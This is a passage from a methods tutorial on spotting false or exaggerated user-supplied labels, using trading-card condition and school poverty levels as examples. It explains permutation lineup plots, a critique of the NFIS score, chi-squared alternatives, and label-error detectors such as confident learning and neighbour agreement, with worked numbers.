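People readily see patterns in random dots, so a researcher needs to know what the plot would look like if the labels had nothing to do with the texts. In *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed treating the plot as the test statistic and a human viewer as the statistical test. *Bringing Visual Inference to the Classroom* (2020) compares this method to a police lineup, in which the suspect stands among decoys.

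To test the condition field, the researcher keeps every point where it is and shuffles the condition labels among the cards 19 times to make 19 decoy plots. MZES Social Science Data Lab's *Visual Inference with R* makes its decoys the same way, by randomly reordering one column of the data. The researcher then puts the real plot in a random position among the decoys and asks someone who hasn't seen it to choose the plot that looks most different. If the labels are unrelated to the positions, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot.

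Using several viewers makes the test stronger. If five people each had a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, three or more would pick it only about 0.1% of the time. This figure is rough because they all see the same real plot, so their choices aren't fully independent. They should at least work separately and, if possible, see different decoys.

As in the Parkinson's disease example, the shuffle has to keep items from the same source together. If the researcher shuffled poverty levels project by project, the real plot might stand out from the shuffled ones just because it has small patches for individual schools. Shuffling the levels among whole schools avoids this.

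The researcher should run the same test on the reference field. If viewers can't find the real plot for either field, the plot is too weak to be useful. If they can find it for team but not for condition, the descriptions have no visible connection with condition, perhaps because sellers rarely mention it. Finding the real plot doesn't prove that the labels are honest. In a plot of the photos, false "mint" labels on cards with blurred photos could form a patch that makes the real plot easy to find.

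### What plots are good for

A plot can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. De Bodt and colleagues say that plots have exposed duplicate items, wrong labels and data processing errors. In their own work, plots of abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers. They also mention that strangely elongated shapes can appear when someone accidentally includes the row number as a feature. On the card website, a tight cluster of points might be hundreds of copies of one description.

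Small patches of the wrong color are also worth investigating. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) studied labels that paid workers had given to the CIFAR-10 photos, where 17–18% of the labels were wrong. To find mistakes that followed a pattern, they trained 1,500 networks, each with a random part of that data left out, and picked out the wrong labels that networks tended to predict whether or not the photo was in their training data.

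They then plotted all the photos with t-SNE, using vectors from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Some of these mistakes formed tight groups inside the cluster for the correct class. For example, workers often labeled one group of deer "horse", and the horse cluster was the nearest other cluster. Some of the animals looked more like moose, which may be why the workers struggled.

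Lim and colleagues knew the true labels, so they could mark the mistakes on the plot. A researcher without the true labels would just see a patch of points labeled "horse" in an area labeled "deer", and only if most of the surrounding labels were right. A patch of "mint" among cards labeled "good" would look much the same. It might come from one seller who exaggerates or one who has a box of mint cards, so the next step is to check the photos in those listings.

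## Measure whether items with the same label share features

The third check looks for vocabulary that distinguishes each class. If sellers label condition honestly, they should describe mint cards in similar terms and other cards differently, so a "mint" class without distinctive vocabulary may be suspicious. Nemoto and Jain measure this with the Normalized Feature Indicative Score (NFIS). The score has serious faults, and accurate labels could have produced the uneven results they found for poverty level. Several older measures work better, but like NFIS, they can't distinguish false labels from texts that contain little information about the label.

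### Scoring one term against one class

NFIS starts from chi-squared, a statistic that compares how often a term and a class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cards have the label "mint", and 100 descriptions contain the word "pristine". The expected counts are in brackets:

| | "Mint" | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "pristine" | 60 (20) | 40 (80) | 100 |
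| Doesn't contain it | 140 (180) | 760 (720) | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A tenth of all descriptions contain the word, so if it had nothing to do with condition, about 20 of the 200 mint cards would have it. To get chi-squared, we square the difference between the actual and expected counts in each cell, divide by the expected count, and add up the results. Every difference here is 40, so chi-squared is 1,600/20 + 1,600/80 + 1,600/180 + 1,600/720 = 111.

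Nemoto and Jain use an equivalent formula:

χ²(*t*, *c*) = *N* × [*p*(*t*, *c*) × *p*(no *t*, not *c*) − *p*(*t*, not *c*) × *p*(no *t*, *c*)]² ÷ [*p*(*t*) × *p*(no *t*) × *p*(*c*) × *p*(not *c*)]

Here *N* is the number of texts, and each *p* is a share of them. For example, *p*(*t*, *c*) is the share that contain term *t* and have label *c*. According to Stanford NLP's *Chi2 Feature selection*, if a term and a label are unrelated, the statistic would exceed 10.83 only once in a thousand times.

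Chi-squared ignores the direction of the relationship between a term and a class. A term can score highly because it is typical of the class or because it is missing from it, as Zheng, Wu and Srihari explain in *Feature Selection for Text Categorization on Imbalanced Data*. "Creased" could therefore count as an indicative term for mint cards. Ignoring direction also makes NFIS useless for fields with only two classes. Every term has the same chi-squared for "mint" as for "not mint", so the two classes always get the same NFIS, however bad the labels are.

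The scores should come from counts of texts. Scikit-learn's *chi2*, the function many Python users would use, expects non-negative whole numbers such as word counts, so the weighted word pairs in Nemoto and Jain's classifier would not be suitable.

### From term scores to NFIS

Nemoto and Jain score every term against every class, add up the *K* highest scores for each class, and divide by the largest score:

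NFIS(*K*; *c*) = sum of the *K* highest χ²(*t*, *c*) ÷ largest χ²

They set *K* to 100. On DonorsChoose, "low poverty" scored far higher than the other three poverty levels, while the four grade bands had more even scores. They concluded that teachers who chose "low poverty" were similar to one another and used similar words. The teachers who chose other levels supposedly came from different populations, probably belonged to a lower poverty level, and didn't describe the poverty they claimed.

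The "highest" level covers everything above the platform's top cut-off and contains more than half of the projects. A group that large and varied may share little vocabulary even if every label is right.

Nemoto and Jain expected one-star and five-star Amazon and Yelp reviews to have strong indicative words, and the ratings in between to be vaguer. Five-star reviews scored highest in both datasets, but one-star reviews did not stand out. The gaps between ratings were smaller than those between poverty levels, which they took to mean that ratings are less inconsistent.

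### Two possible maximums

The printed formula divides by the "argmax" of a class's scores. An argmax is the term that has the highest score, rather than the score itself, so the formula makes no sense as written. They presumably meant the maximum, but it could be the highest score within each class or the highest across all classes. The choice can reverse the results:

| | Scores of its top 100 terms | NFIS with its own maximum | NFIS with a shared maximum |
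|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | One term scores 100, 99 score 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Class B | All 100 score 1 | 100 | 1.00 |

Using each class's own maximum gives a class a high NFIS when its top terms have similar scores, even if all of them are weak. Suppose a million common terms have no connection with a class. By chance, the highest score would be about 24 and the hundredth-highest about 15, which gives an NFIS of about 70 out of 100, so a class with purely random labels would look very consistent.

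More data can also change this version of the score. Suppose a class has one distinctive term that scores 20 and 99 others that score 10 by chance, so its NFIS is 50.5. With ten times as many texts, the distinctive term would score about 200, while the others would still score about 10 because chance scores don't grow with the data. The NFIS would then fall to about 6.

The formula's notation refers to the scores of a single class, which suggests each class's own maximum. But Nemoto and Jain interpret a high NFIS as a sign of many indicative terms, which fits a maximum shared across classes better. For anyone who wants to reuse the measure, the 2021 journal version and the notebooks in the public code repository, box-key's *Subjective-Class-Issue*, may show which maximum was used.

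### The effect of class size

Correcting the formula would not be enough, because chi-squared depends on how common the class is. The table below scores two invented terms using Nemoto and Jain's class counts. One is a common word that appears in 20% of the texts in a class and 10% of the texts outside it. The other is a rare phrase that appears in only 20 texts, all in the class.

| Class | Share of projects | Score of the common word | Score of the rare phrase |
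|---|---|---|---|
| Highest poverty | 59% | 2,900 | 14 |
| High poverty | 24% | 2,700 | 62 |
| Moderate poverty | 14% | 1,900 | 125 |
| Low poverty | 3% | 450 | 726 |
| Grades PreK–2 | 32% | 3,100 | 42 |
| Grades 3–5 | 31% | 3,000 | 44 |
| Grades 6–8 | 19% | 2,400 | 85 |
| Grades 9–12 | 18% | 2,300 | 92 |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, but the scores differ widely. A rare phrase scores about 50 times as much for "low poverty" as for "highest poverty", while its scores for the four grade bands differ by a factor of about two. This resembles the pattern in Nemoto and Jain's chart, and it can arise even if every label is true. The name of a school or town could easily be such a phrase, because all of a school's projects usually have the same poverty level.

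There are also very many rare phrases. Nemoto and Jain's classifier used more than seven million word pairs, and if they computed NFIS on the same pairs, most probably appeared in very few texts. Forman (2003) notes in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification* that easily half of the distinct words in a collection may occur only once, and that chi-squared behaves erratically when expected counts are very small. A pair that occurs in only one project has a chi-squared of 36 if that project is labeled "low poverty", which is more than three times the 1-in-1,000 threshold, but only 0.7 if it is labeled "highest poverty".

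"Low poverty" could therefore look distinctive even if the labels were random. Suppose a million pairs each appear in exactly two projects. If we shuffled the labels, about 720 of these pairs would appear only in "low poverty" projects, and each would score 73. A pair would almost never score that high for "highest poverty" by chance.

Yang and Pedersen found in *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* that chi-squared scores correlate strongly with how many documents contain a term. Common words therefore tend to score higher, so it isn't certain that rare phrases caused the result. But the classifier's errors fit that explanation. Its "low poverty" predictions were usually right, but it missed most of the projects with that label. A few phrases found only in "low poverty" texts could produce that pattern. If those texts were as consistent as Nemoto and Jain believed,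 the classifier should have found more of them, although the rarity of the class also made them harder to find.

Overlapping word pairs create a smaller problem. The phrase "free or reduced price lunch" contains four neighboring pairs, which would all get similar scores, so one recurring phrase can take up several of the top 100 places.

### No threshold and a prediction made too late

Nemoto and Jain judge their charts by eye. They give no rule for how uneven the scores must be before a field counts as subjective, and they don't test whether the unevenness could be due to chance. A permutation test that shuffles the poverty levels among whole schools would at least provide a baseline. If the shuffled "low poverty" class also scores far higher than the rest, the chart contains no evidence about the real labels.

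Nemoto and Jain also predicted that "low poverty" would have more indicative terms only after seeing that most "low poverty" labels matched the census level and most other labels didn't. The census comparison used the wrong measure of poverty, so the prediction that the chart matches had no sound basis. The chart also can't show that the method works without true labels, because they used supposed true labels to decide what to look for. A researcher with only the recorded labels wouldn't know which class to expect at the top, and could invent an explanation for any of the four.

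### Sturdier measures

The following measures have clearer meanings than NFIS. The first three are for terms and other features that are present or absent, Fisher's ratio is for numeric features, and the last two are for embeddings.

| Measure | Formula | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | *P*(*t* in class *c*) − *P*(*t* in other classes) | To compare a term across classes of different sizes |
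| Cramér's V | √(χ² ÷ (*N* × (*k* − 1))), where *k* is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller | To compare associations in datasets of different sizes |
| Mutual information | Σ *P*(*t*, *c*) × log₂[*P*(*t*, *c*) ÷ (*P*(*t*) × *P*(*c*))], summed over every combination | To find how much a term reveals about the label |
| Fisher's ratio | (μ₁ − μ₂)² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²) | To see whether a number, such as price, separates two classes |
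| Silhouette | (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b* | To see whether each class forms one compact group |
| Nearest-neighbor ratio | Average distance to the nearest item in the same class ÷ average distance to the nearest item in another class | To compare classes that may form several groups |

**Difference in rates.** "Pristine" appears in 30% of the mint descriptions and 5% of the others, a difference of 25 percentage points. Unlike chi-squared, this difference stays the same when a class becomes rarer, as long as the rates don't change. It is also easy to explain, and its sign shows whether the term is more or less common in the class than outside it.

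A difference of five percentage points means more for a rare term than a common one. Forman allows for this with bi-normal separation, which converts each rate to a position on a bell curve before subtracting. Rates of 6% and 1% are then 0.77 apart, while rates of 50% and 45% are only 0.13 apart. Forman compared twelve ways to choose terms for a classifier on 229 text classification problems. Bi-normal separation gave the best results in most situations, and its advantage was largest when the classes were very uneven in size. Forman didn't test whether it can detect false labels.

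**Cramér's V** turns chi-squared into an effect size between 0 and 1. In the example, V is √(111/1,000), or 0.33. With ten times as many cards and the same proportions, chi-squared would be 1,111, but V would still be 0.33.

V can be small for a rare class even when a word is much more common in that class than elsewhere. In an example from Stanford NLP, the word "export" appears in 49 of 190 documents about poultry (26%) and 27,652 of 801,758 others (3%). Chi-squared is 284, which is overwhelming evidence of a connection, but V is only 0.02 because so few documents are about poultry. Before using V to compare classes, a researcher should sample the same number of items from each and drop terms that appear in only a handful of texts.

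Chi-squared is still useful for finding terms worth reading. According to Stanford NLP's *Assessing chi-square as a feature selection method* (2008), it is acceptable for ranking terms, but not for claims about whether they are related to a class. If a researcher tests thousands of terms, many will appear related to a class by chance.

**Mutual information.** The word "pristine" provides 0.064 bits of information about whether a card has the label "mint". One card in five has that label, so the uncertainty about the label is 0.72 bits, and the word accounts for about 9% of it. This percentage can be compared across fields with different classes. Some authors use the name "mutual information" for a different score, which performed poorly in Yang and Pedersen's tests because it favored rare terms. The version in the table averages over every combination of term and class, and Zheng and colleagues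 call it information gain or expected mutual information.

**Fisher's ratio.** Suppose mint cards have an average asking price of $50 and other cards $30, with a standard deviation of $10 in both classes. Fisher's ratio is 20² ÷ (10² + 10²) = 2. In *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018), Lorena, Garcia and colleagues handle more than two classes by dividing the spread of the class averages by the spread within the classes. They then convert the largest ratio of any feature to 1 ÷ (1 + ratio), so that higher values mean a harder problem. They call the result F1, which is unrelated to the F1 score for classifiers.

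Fisher's ratio works best when each class follows a bell curve. In *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, Ho (2003) gives the example of two classes that form rings, one inside the other. The classes don't overlap, but their averages are the same, so the ratio is zero.

**Silhouette and nearest-neighbor ratio.** An item's silhouette compares *a*, its average distance to other items in its class, with *b*, its average distance to items in the closest other class. A card with *a* = 4 and *b* = 5 has a silhouette of (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. The average silhouette over all the cards describes the whole field. It is 1 when the classes are perfectly separate and near 0 when they are mixed.

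The silhouette is a poor choice if the embedding groups cards by player, because the mint cards will be scattered among many groups and even honest labels would score near zero. The nearest-neighbor ratio, which Ho describes, works better here because it uses only the distances from each card to the nearest card with the same label and the nearest with a different label. If those distances average 2 and 3 units, the ratio is 0.67. A ratio near 1 suggests that the classes are mixed. This measure also favors common classes, since an item is more likely to have a close neighbor in a large class, so the class sizes should again be equal.

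Lorena and colleagues' R package, ECoL, calculates a range of such complexity measures, and *problexity* (2022) does so in Python for two-class problems. Ho warns that small samples can make a simple problem look complex, or a complex one look simple, so fields should also have the same number of items.

A poor result on any of these measures, like a poor classifier score, can mean that the features are unrelated to what the labels describe. Ho's example is a collection of seashells labeled with the time of day somebody picked them up. The shells' shapes can't show that time, even if the labels are accurate.

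### How the measures respond to wrong labels

Wrong labels blend the vocabulary of the classes. If a share α of the recorded "mint" labels and a share β of the other labels are wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the text, then

recorded difference in rates = (1 − α − β) × true difference

Wrong labels shrink a classifier's margin above an AUC of 0.5 by the same factor. In the "pristine" example, suppose the original table showed the true labels. Someone then gives 40 of the 200 mint cards another label and labels 40 of the other cards "mint", without looking at the descriptions. Now α is 0.2 and β is 0.05, so the difference falls from 25 points to about 19. Chi-squared falls by 44%, from 111 to about 63, even though only 8% of the labels are wrong.

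Motivated errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose the sellers of 40 good cards in the original table add "pristine" to their descriptions and change the label to "mint". Chi-squared rises from 111 to 201, so the field looks more consistent even though it has more false labels.

Some complexity measures are too sensitive to a single error. Lorena and colleagues describe one, the volume of the overlapping region, that uses only the lowest and highest values in each class. Suppose "good" cards have corner sharpness scores from 0 to 5 and "mint" cards from 6 to 10, so the classes don't overlap. If one seller labels a card with a score of 1 "mint", the overlap jumps to 40% of the whole range. A thousand such sellers would produce the same figure. The measure also multiplies the overlaps of all the features together, which makes it misleading when there are many features. An overlap of 90%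 in each of an embedding's 300 dimensions gives a product of almost zero, which looks like near-perfect separation.

*Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) tests a newer measure on 19 datasets with added label noise. The method trains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct items, for each class. It then checks whether the autoencoder for an item's labeled class reconstructs it better than the others do. The measured classification difficulty depended on the kind of noise as well as the amount. Mistakes on items near the border between classes affected it less on average than random mistakes did. When the mistakes always went from certain classes to certain others, each additional mistake mattered less as the noise increased, because the errors shifted the border.

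This is a problem for detecting distortion, since sellers probably exaggerate most often on borderline cards and nearly always in the same direction. The method can also estimate a noise rate, but that rate includes genuine uncertainty about the classes, so it doesn't estimate how many users lied.

A more elaborate measure isn't necessarily more sensitive. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, a 2026 study of small neural networks, found that the statistical complexity of a classifier's predictions was not competitive at detecting corrupted labels. The conclusions cover only one type of network, two small datasets and artificial noise, so the measure might do better in other settings.

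Researchers can test a measure on their own data by adding errors to the reference field, as they would for a classifier. They should start with random errors, then move borderline items up the scale, and finally change labels together with the words that describe them. If the measure hardly changes when they move borderline items, or improves when they change labels and words together, a good score for the suspect field is no reason to trust its labels.

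## Score individual labels against similar items

The checks so far apply to a whole field or class. To find individual labels that may be wrong, a researcher can compare each label with the labels of similar items, or with a classifier's prediction. This works well when a few wrong labels are scattered among many right ones. But if most users in some group give the same false label, the comparison can flag the honest users' labels instead.

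### Neighbor agreement

The simplest score is neighbor agreement, the share of an item's nearest neighbors in an embedding that have the same label. Suppose a seller labels a card "mint". Of the ten cards with the most similar photos, two are labeled "mint", seven "good" and one "poor", so the card's neighbor agreement is 20%.

Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, built a method called SimiFeat on this idea. It can use an embedding from a model that wasn't trained on the suspect labels and so can't have memorized them. The voting version flags a label if it differs from the most common label among the neighbors, so it would flag this card's label.

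The ranking version also accounts for whether the neighbors agree on an alternative label. It divides the share of neighbors with the item's own label by the square root of the sum of the squared shares for every label, which here gives 0.2 ÷ √(0.2² + 0.7² + 0.1²) = 0.27. A "mint" card with four "mint" and six "good" neighbors scores 0.55. One with four "mint", three "good" and three "poor" neighbors scores 0.69, because the other neighbors are split between two labels. SimiFeat then flags the lowest-scoring items in each class, setting the number to flag by estimating the noise rate from how often similar items have matching labels. As the sleeve example showed, that estimate can count ambiguous items as mislabeled.

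Ten neighbors is a compromise. Suppose there are two classes and 40% of labels are wrong. If an item and its neighbors all have the same true class, most of their labels will be right 54% of the time with five neighbors, 75% with ten and 83% with twenty. But the more neighbors are used, the more likely some are to belong to another class.

The embedding matters more than the number of neighbors. Zhu and colleagues tested the ranking version on the CIFAR-10 photos, using labels from paid workers, about 16% of which were wrong. Its F1 for finding the wrong labels was 0.87 with CLIP embeddings, but 0.60 with embeddings from a network trained on a different photo collection. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), which adapts SimiFeat to locating objects in images, also describes the method as sensitive to the embedding and the distance measure. An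 embedding that groups cards by player would therefore be a poor choice here too.

### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each label with a classifier's predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, designed it to work with any classifier that outputs probabilities, and they released it as a free Python package, cleanlab. Here is how it would work on ten cards:

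| Card | Recorded label | Probability of "mint" | Probability of "not mint" | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mint | 0.9 | 0.1 | Mint |
| 2 | Mint | 0.9 | 0.1 | Mint |
| 3 | Mint | 0.8 | 0.2 | Mint |
| 4 | Mint | 0.7 | 0.3 | Mint |
| 5 | Mint | 0.3 | 0.7 | Neither |
| 6 | Mint | 0.2 | 0.8 | Not mint |
| 7 | Not mint | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 8 | Not mint | 0.2 | 0.8 | Not mint |
| 9 | Not mint | 0.2 | 0.8 | Not mint |
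| 10 | Not mint | 0.1 | 0.9 | Not mint |

1. Get each card's probabilities by cross-validation. These are out-of-sample probabilities.
2. Set a threshold for each class. The six cards recorded as "mint" have an average "mint" probability of 0.63, so that is the threshold for mint. The four recorded as "not mint" have an average "not mint" probability of 0.75.
3. Count a card toward a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, use the class with the higher probability. If it reaches neither, as with cards 5 and 7, leave it out.
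4. Put the results in a table of confident counts:

| | Probably mint | Probably not mint |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as "mint" | 4 | 1 |
| Recorded as "not mint" | 0 | 3 |

5. Scale each row up to the full number of cards with that label. The five counted cards in the top row stand for six, so the one apparent error becomes 1.2. The estimated noise rate is 1.2 ÷ 10, or 12%.

The method flags card 6. A simpler rule that flagged every card whose label differs from its likelier class would also flag card 5. Confident learning doesn't flag card 5 because its "not mint" probability of 0.7 is lower than usual for cards labeled "not mint". Separate thresholds for each class help when one class is rare or when the classifier is overconfident about one class.

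Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this procedure finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. The main conditions are that labeling errors depend only on the true class, that the classifier's probabilities fall on the correct side of each threshold, and that mint cards are more likely than other cards to be labeled "mint" (and likewise for every other class).

Ambiguous items break these conditions. In the sleeve example, honest sellers record "mint" for 70% of sleeved cards and 30% of loose ones. Both thresholds are then 0.58, so confident learning flags every sleeved card recorded as "not mint" and every loose card recorded as "mint". It estimates a noise rate of 30% even though every label is right.

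### Scores from the course of training

A neural network usually learns common patterns before it memorizes exceptions. It therefore tends to give a wrong label a low probability, and so a high loss, for more epochs (passes through the training data) than a correct label.

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) describes several scores based on this. One, the area under the margin, is the network's score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label, averaged over the epochs. If a card's margins over four epochs are −3, −2, −1 and 2, the network ends up predicting the recorded label, but the average of −1 is still suspicious. Another score, TracIn, measures how strongly training on an item changes the network's loss for that same item. A third method continues training on a separate part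 of the data and records which of the original labels the network forgets first.

Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, used each image's losses from every training epoch. They reversed 648 of the labels that specialists had given to 10,788 photos of the back of the eye when checking for diabetic eye disease. They then trained a network for eight epochs and summarized each photo's losses with six numbers, such as the average loss and the size of the biggest drop. An algorithm used those numbers to divide the photos into two groups. The suspicious group contained 488 of the 648 wrong labels, or 75%, and 492 correct ones.

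Restoring the correct labels in that group raised a retrained network's accuracy from 95.93% to 96.50%, close to the 96.57% it reached with no wrong labels. But the errors in this test were random. Many of the errors the method missed were on poor photos or photos with little visible damage, which are probably the photos doctors would mislabel in practice. The method might well do worse on doctors' own mistakes.

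### The label-swap audit

Scores from the course of training are no help to someone who receives a finished model without its training records. By then the network may have memorized the wrong labels, so their losses look normal. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, released a method for this situation in November 2026. The label-swap audit needs only the trained model and its training data:

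1. For each item, calculate the gradient, which shows how each of the network's internal numbers should change to make the recorded label more likely.
2. Ignore the plus and minus signs and divide by the total. This gives the item's allocation, the share of the change that falls on each number.
3. Average the allocations of all items with each recorded label.
4. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the item's allocation. Give the item that label and calculate its allocation again.
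5. Flag the item if it fits the new label better than the recorded one. The fit is its similarity to the average for its label, minus its highest similarity to any other class's average.

Suppose a card labeled "mint" has a similarity of 0.80 to the mint average and 0.85 to the good average, so its fit is −0.05. With the label "good", its similarities to the mint and good averages are 0.75 and 0.95, so its fit is 0.20 and the audit flags the card.

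When a model memorizes a label, the gradient gets smaller but keeps much of its pattern, which depends on both the photo and the label. A "good" card labeled "mint" has the content of one class and the label of another, so it doesn't fit either class until someone corrects the label.

Li and colleagues tested this on the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, about 40% of which were wrong, after their networks had memorized at least 99% of the errors. The audit separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of about 0.96, compared with about 0.75 for the loss. Checking 5,000 images took less than half a minute.

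The audit has little advantage for someone who can train a new network and stop early, since the loss alone had an AUC of 0.98 on the same labels after two epochs. The audit was also much weaker on text, with an average AUC of 0.72 across nine tests, which seriously limits its use for checking labels against written descriptions. In most of the text tests with artificial errors, it estimated a noise rate between 1% and 12% once the model had memorized the labels, when the true rate was about 40%.

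It could still be useful when a website can't share its listings, because the website can run the calculation itself and send an auditor 2*K* + 4 numbers per item, where *K* is the number of classes. For a condition field with three classes, that is ten numbers per card.

### How many flagged labels people confirmed

In the largest check of flagged labels, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten well-known test sets that researchers use to compare models. They used confident learning to find suspicious labels, then showed each one to five paid online workers, except in the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon, where they checked only a sample. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

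| Dataset | Where the labels came from | Flags checked | Confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | The digits people were told to copy | 100 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, photos | People filtering search results | 275 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, photos | People filtering search results | 2,235 | 26% |
| Caltech-256, photos | People filtering search results | 2,360 | 19% |
| ImageNet, photos | Paid online workers | 5,440 | 54% |
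| QuickDraw, doodles | The word a player was told to draw | 2,500 | 75% |
| 20 Newsgroups, posts | The newsgroup the author posted in | 93 | 88% |
| IMDB, film reviews | The reviewer's own score | 1,310 | 55% |
| Amazon, product reviews | The customer's star rating | 1,000 | 73% |
| AudioSet, sound clips | Three people rating each clip | 307 | 90% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. A flag is therefore a good reason to look at an item but not enough to accuse the user who labeled it, although many flags against one user may be stronger evidence.

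The review datasets most closely match the problem of user-provided labels. Workers could judge only whether a review's text matched its rating. Some mismatches were probably accidental, since the earlier work on confident learning found one-star reviews full of praise. One reviewer admitted to giving five stars under duress and would rather have given three. The method also flagged sarcastic reviews, such as a one-star review saying that more generic R&B was just what the world needed.

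The study left out two-star and four-star Amazon reviews because they are hard to tell apart from one-star and five-star reviews and could have inflated the error count. A seller who calls a good card "mint" raises the label by one similar step, so the 73% doesn't show how well the method would work on exaggerated condition labels.

Checking only the flagged labels can't reveal the errors that the method missed, so experts examined 1,934 ImageNet photos, about half of them flagged. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Because 89% of the photos in the full set were unflagged, these rates imply that confident learning found only about a quarter of the errors. They also imply that nearly 20% of all the labels were wrong, compared with the 6% that the workers had confirmed. In more than half of the unflagged errors, the photo showed both the labeled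 object and something else, so the label was more incomplete than false.

### Human errors are harder to find than artificial ones

Researchers often test these methods by changing labels at random, so they know which ones are wrong. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, showed that this can make the wrong method look best. They compared several scores, including self-confidence, which is the predicted probability of the recorded label, and entropy, which measures how unsure the classifier is and ignores the recorded label.

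On food photos from the web, the 100 most suspicious items by entropy contained errors at 5.4 times the normal rate, the best result of any score. On CIFAR-10 photos with artificial errors, the top 100 by entropy contained errors at only a tenth of the normal rate. One likely reason is that the web errors include photos that show none of the listed dishes, so a classifier's predictions for them are uncertain, while randomly changing a label doesn't make a clear photo harder to classify. Self-confidence was more dependable, since its top 100 contained errors at about five times the normal rate on both datasets.

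The comparison by Srikanth and colleagues also has no overall winner. They tested SimiFeat, TracIn, confident learning and a faster variant of confident learning, all with the same CLIP image model. On CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform random errors, the best F1 was 0.97. On labels from human workers, of which 17% were wrong, TracIn did best with 0.91. The hardest test used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and replaced about 10% of the labels with the wrong class that a network rated most likely. The best F1 on that test was 0.62. Part of the drop is due to the lower noise rate, since a high F1 is easier to reach when more labels are wrong. But errors between lookalike classes are also more realistic than random ones.

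The 2026 results from Li and colleagues compare the methods more directly. This table shows how many labels were wrong in samples of 5,000 training images and how many each method estimated were wrong. The label-swap audit used only the final network, while confident learning needed four more training runs.

| Images | Source of the errors | Labels truly wrong | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
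|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Human | 16.5% | 14.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial, uniform | 20.3% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Human, noisiest labels | 39.4% | 34.3% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial, uniform | 58.4% | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Human | 41.3% | 34.7% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Artificial, uniform | 60.4% | 58.7% | 56.2% |
| Food photos | Web search terms | 19.2% | 19.8% | 13.1% |

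Both methods give nearly accurate estimates for artificial errors but underestimate human ones. People tend to confuse similar things. In CIFAR-100, about a third of the wrong human labels named a class from the same family as the right one, such as another kind of tree. The audit found 28% of those within-family errors and 54% of the rest. Exaggerated labels on borderline cards may be as hard to find as the within-family errors.

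A method can estimate the share of wrong labels accurately and still flag many correct ones. On the food photos, confident learning's estimate of 19.8% was almost exactly the true rate, but only 46% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The estimate was close because the method missed about as many errors as it falsely flagged.

### When most of a group exaggerates

All of these methods assume that the right label is the most common one among similar items, though it doesn't have to be in the majority. With ten classes and 60% of labels wrong, the right label still gets 40% and each wrong one gets less than 7% if the errors are spread evenly. But users with the same motive tend to choose the same false label, which can easily become the most common.

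Suppose 100 cards in good condition have blurred photos and, as in the earlier example, 70 of the sellers record "mint" and 30 record "good". If each card's neighbors all come from this group, about seven of its ten neighbors will be labeled "mint". A vote among the neighbors would flag about 27 of the 30 honest labels and only about 7 of the 70 false ones. The vote would be right about roughly ten cards, because those cards happen to have mostly honest neighbors. Deleting the flagged cards would raise the share of false labels in the group from 70% to about 95%.

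Confident learning's results depend on the other cards. Suppose the site also has 100 good cards with sharp photos, 10 of them recorded as "mint", and the classifier learns these rates exactly. The threshold for "mint" is then 0.63. The blurred cards have a "mint" probability of 0.70, so the method counts them all as mint and flags the 30 honest sellers' labels. If we add 100 truly mint cards that the classifier recognizes, the threshold rises to 0.83 and the blurred cards no longer reach it. Their "good" probability of 0.30 is also below the threshold for that class, so the method leaves out the whole group and estimates a noise rate of about 5%, although 27% of the labels are wrong.

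Confident learning can succeed if sellers exaggerate equally often on all good cards. Suppose there are 100 truly mint cards, all labeled correctly, and 100 good cards, of which 70 are labeled "mint" regardless of how they look in the photo. Suppose also that the classifier can tell the two kinds of card apart. The thresholds are then 0.88 for "mint" and 0.30 for "good". Good cards have a "mint" probability of 0.70, which is below the "mint" threshold, and a "good" probability of 0.30, which just meets the "good" threshold. The method therefore flags the 70 false labels and none of the correct ones. Real predictions would vary around 0.30, so the method would miss some of the false labels, but a vote among neighbors would still flag the honest sellers' "good" labels.

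One way to handle a dishonest majority is to use a classifier that never learns from the recorded labels. Srikanth and colleagues tried this by using CLIP to find the class name that best matched each photo, then flagging any label that differed. This method was usually worse than the others when few labels were wrong, but much better than all of them when 60% of the labels were replaced with lookalike classes. A researcher could similarly compare each card's photo with descriptions of the three conditions, though the blurred photos probably aren't clear enough to show the condition.

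### Deleting flagged items can remove rare but correct ones

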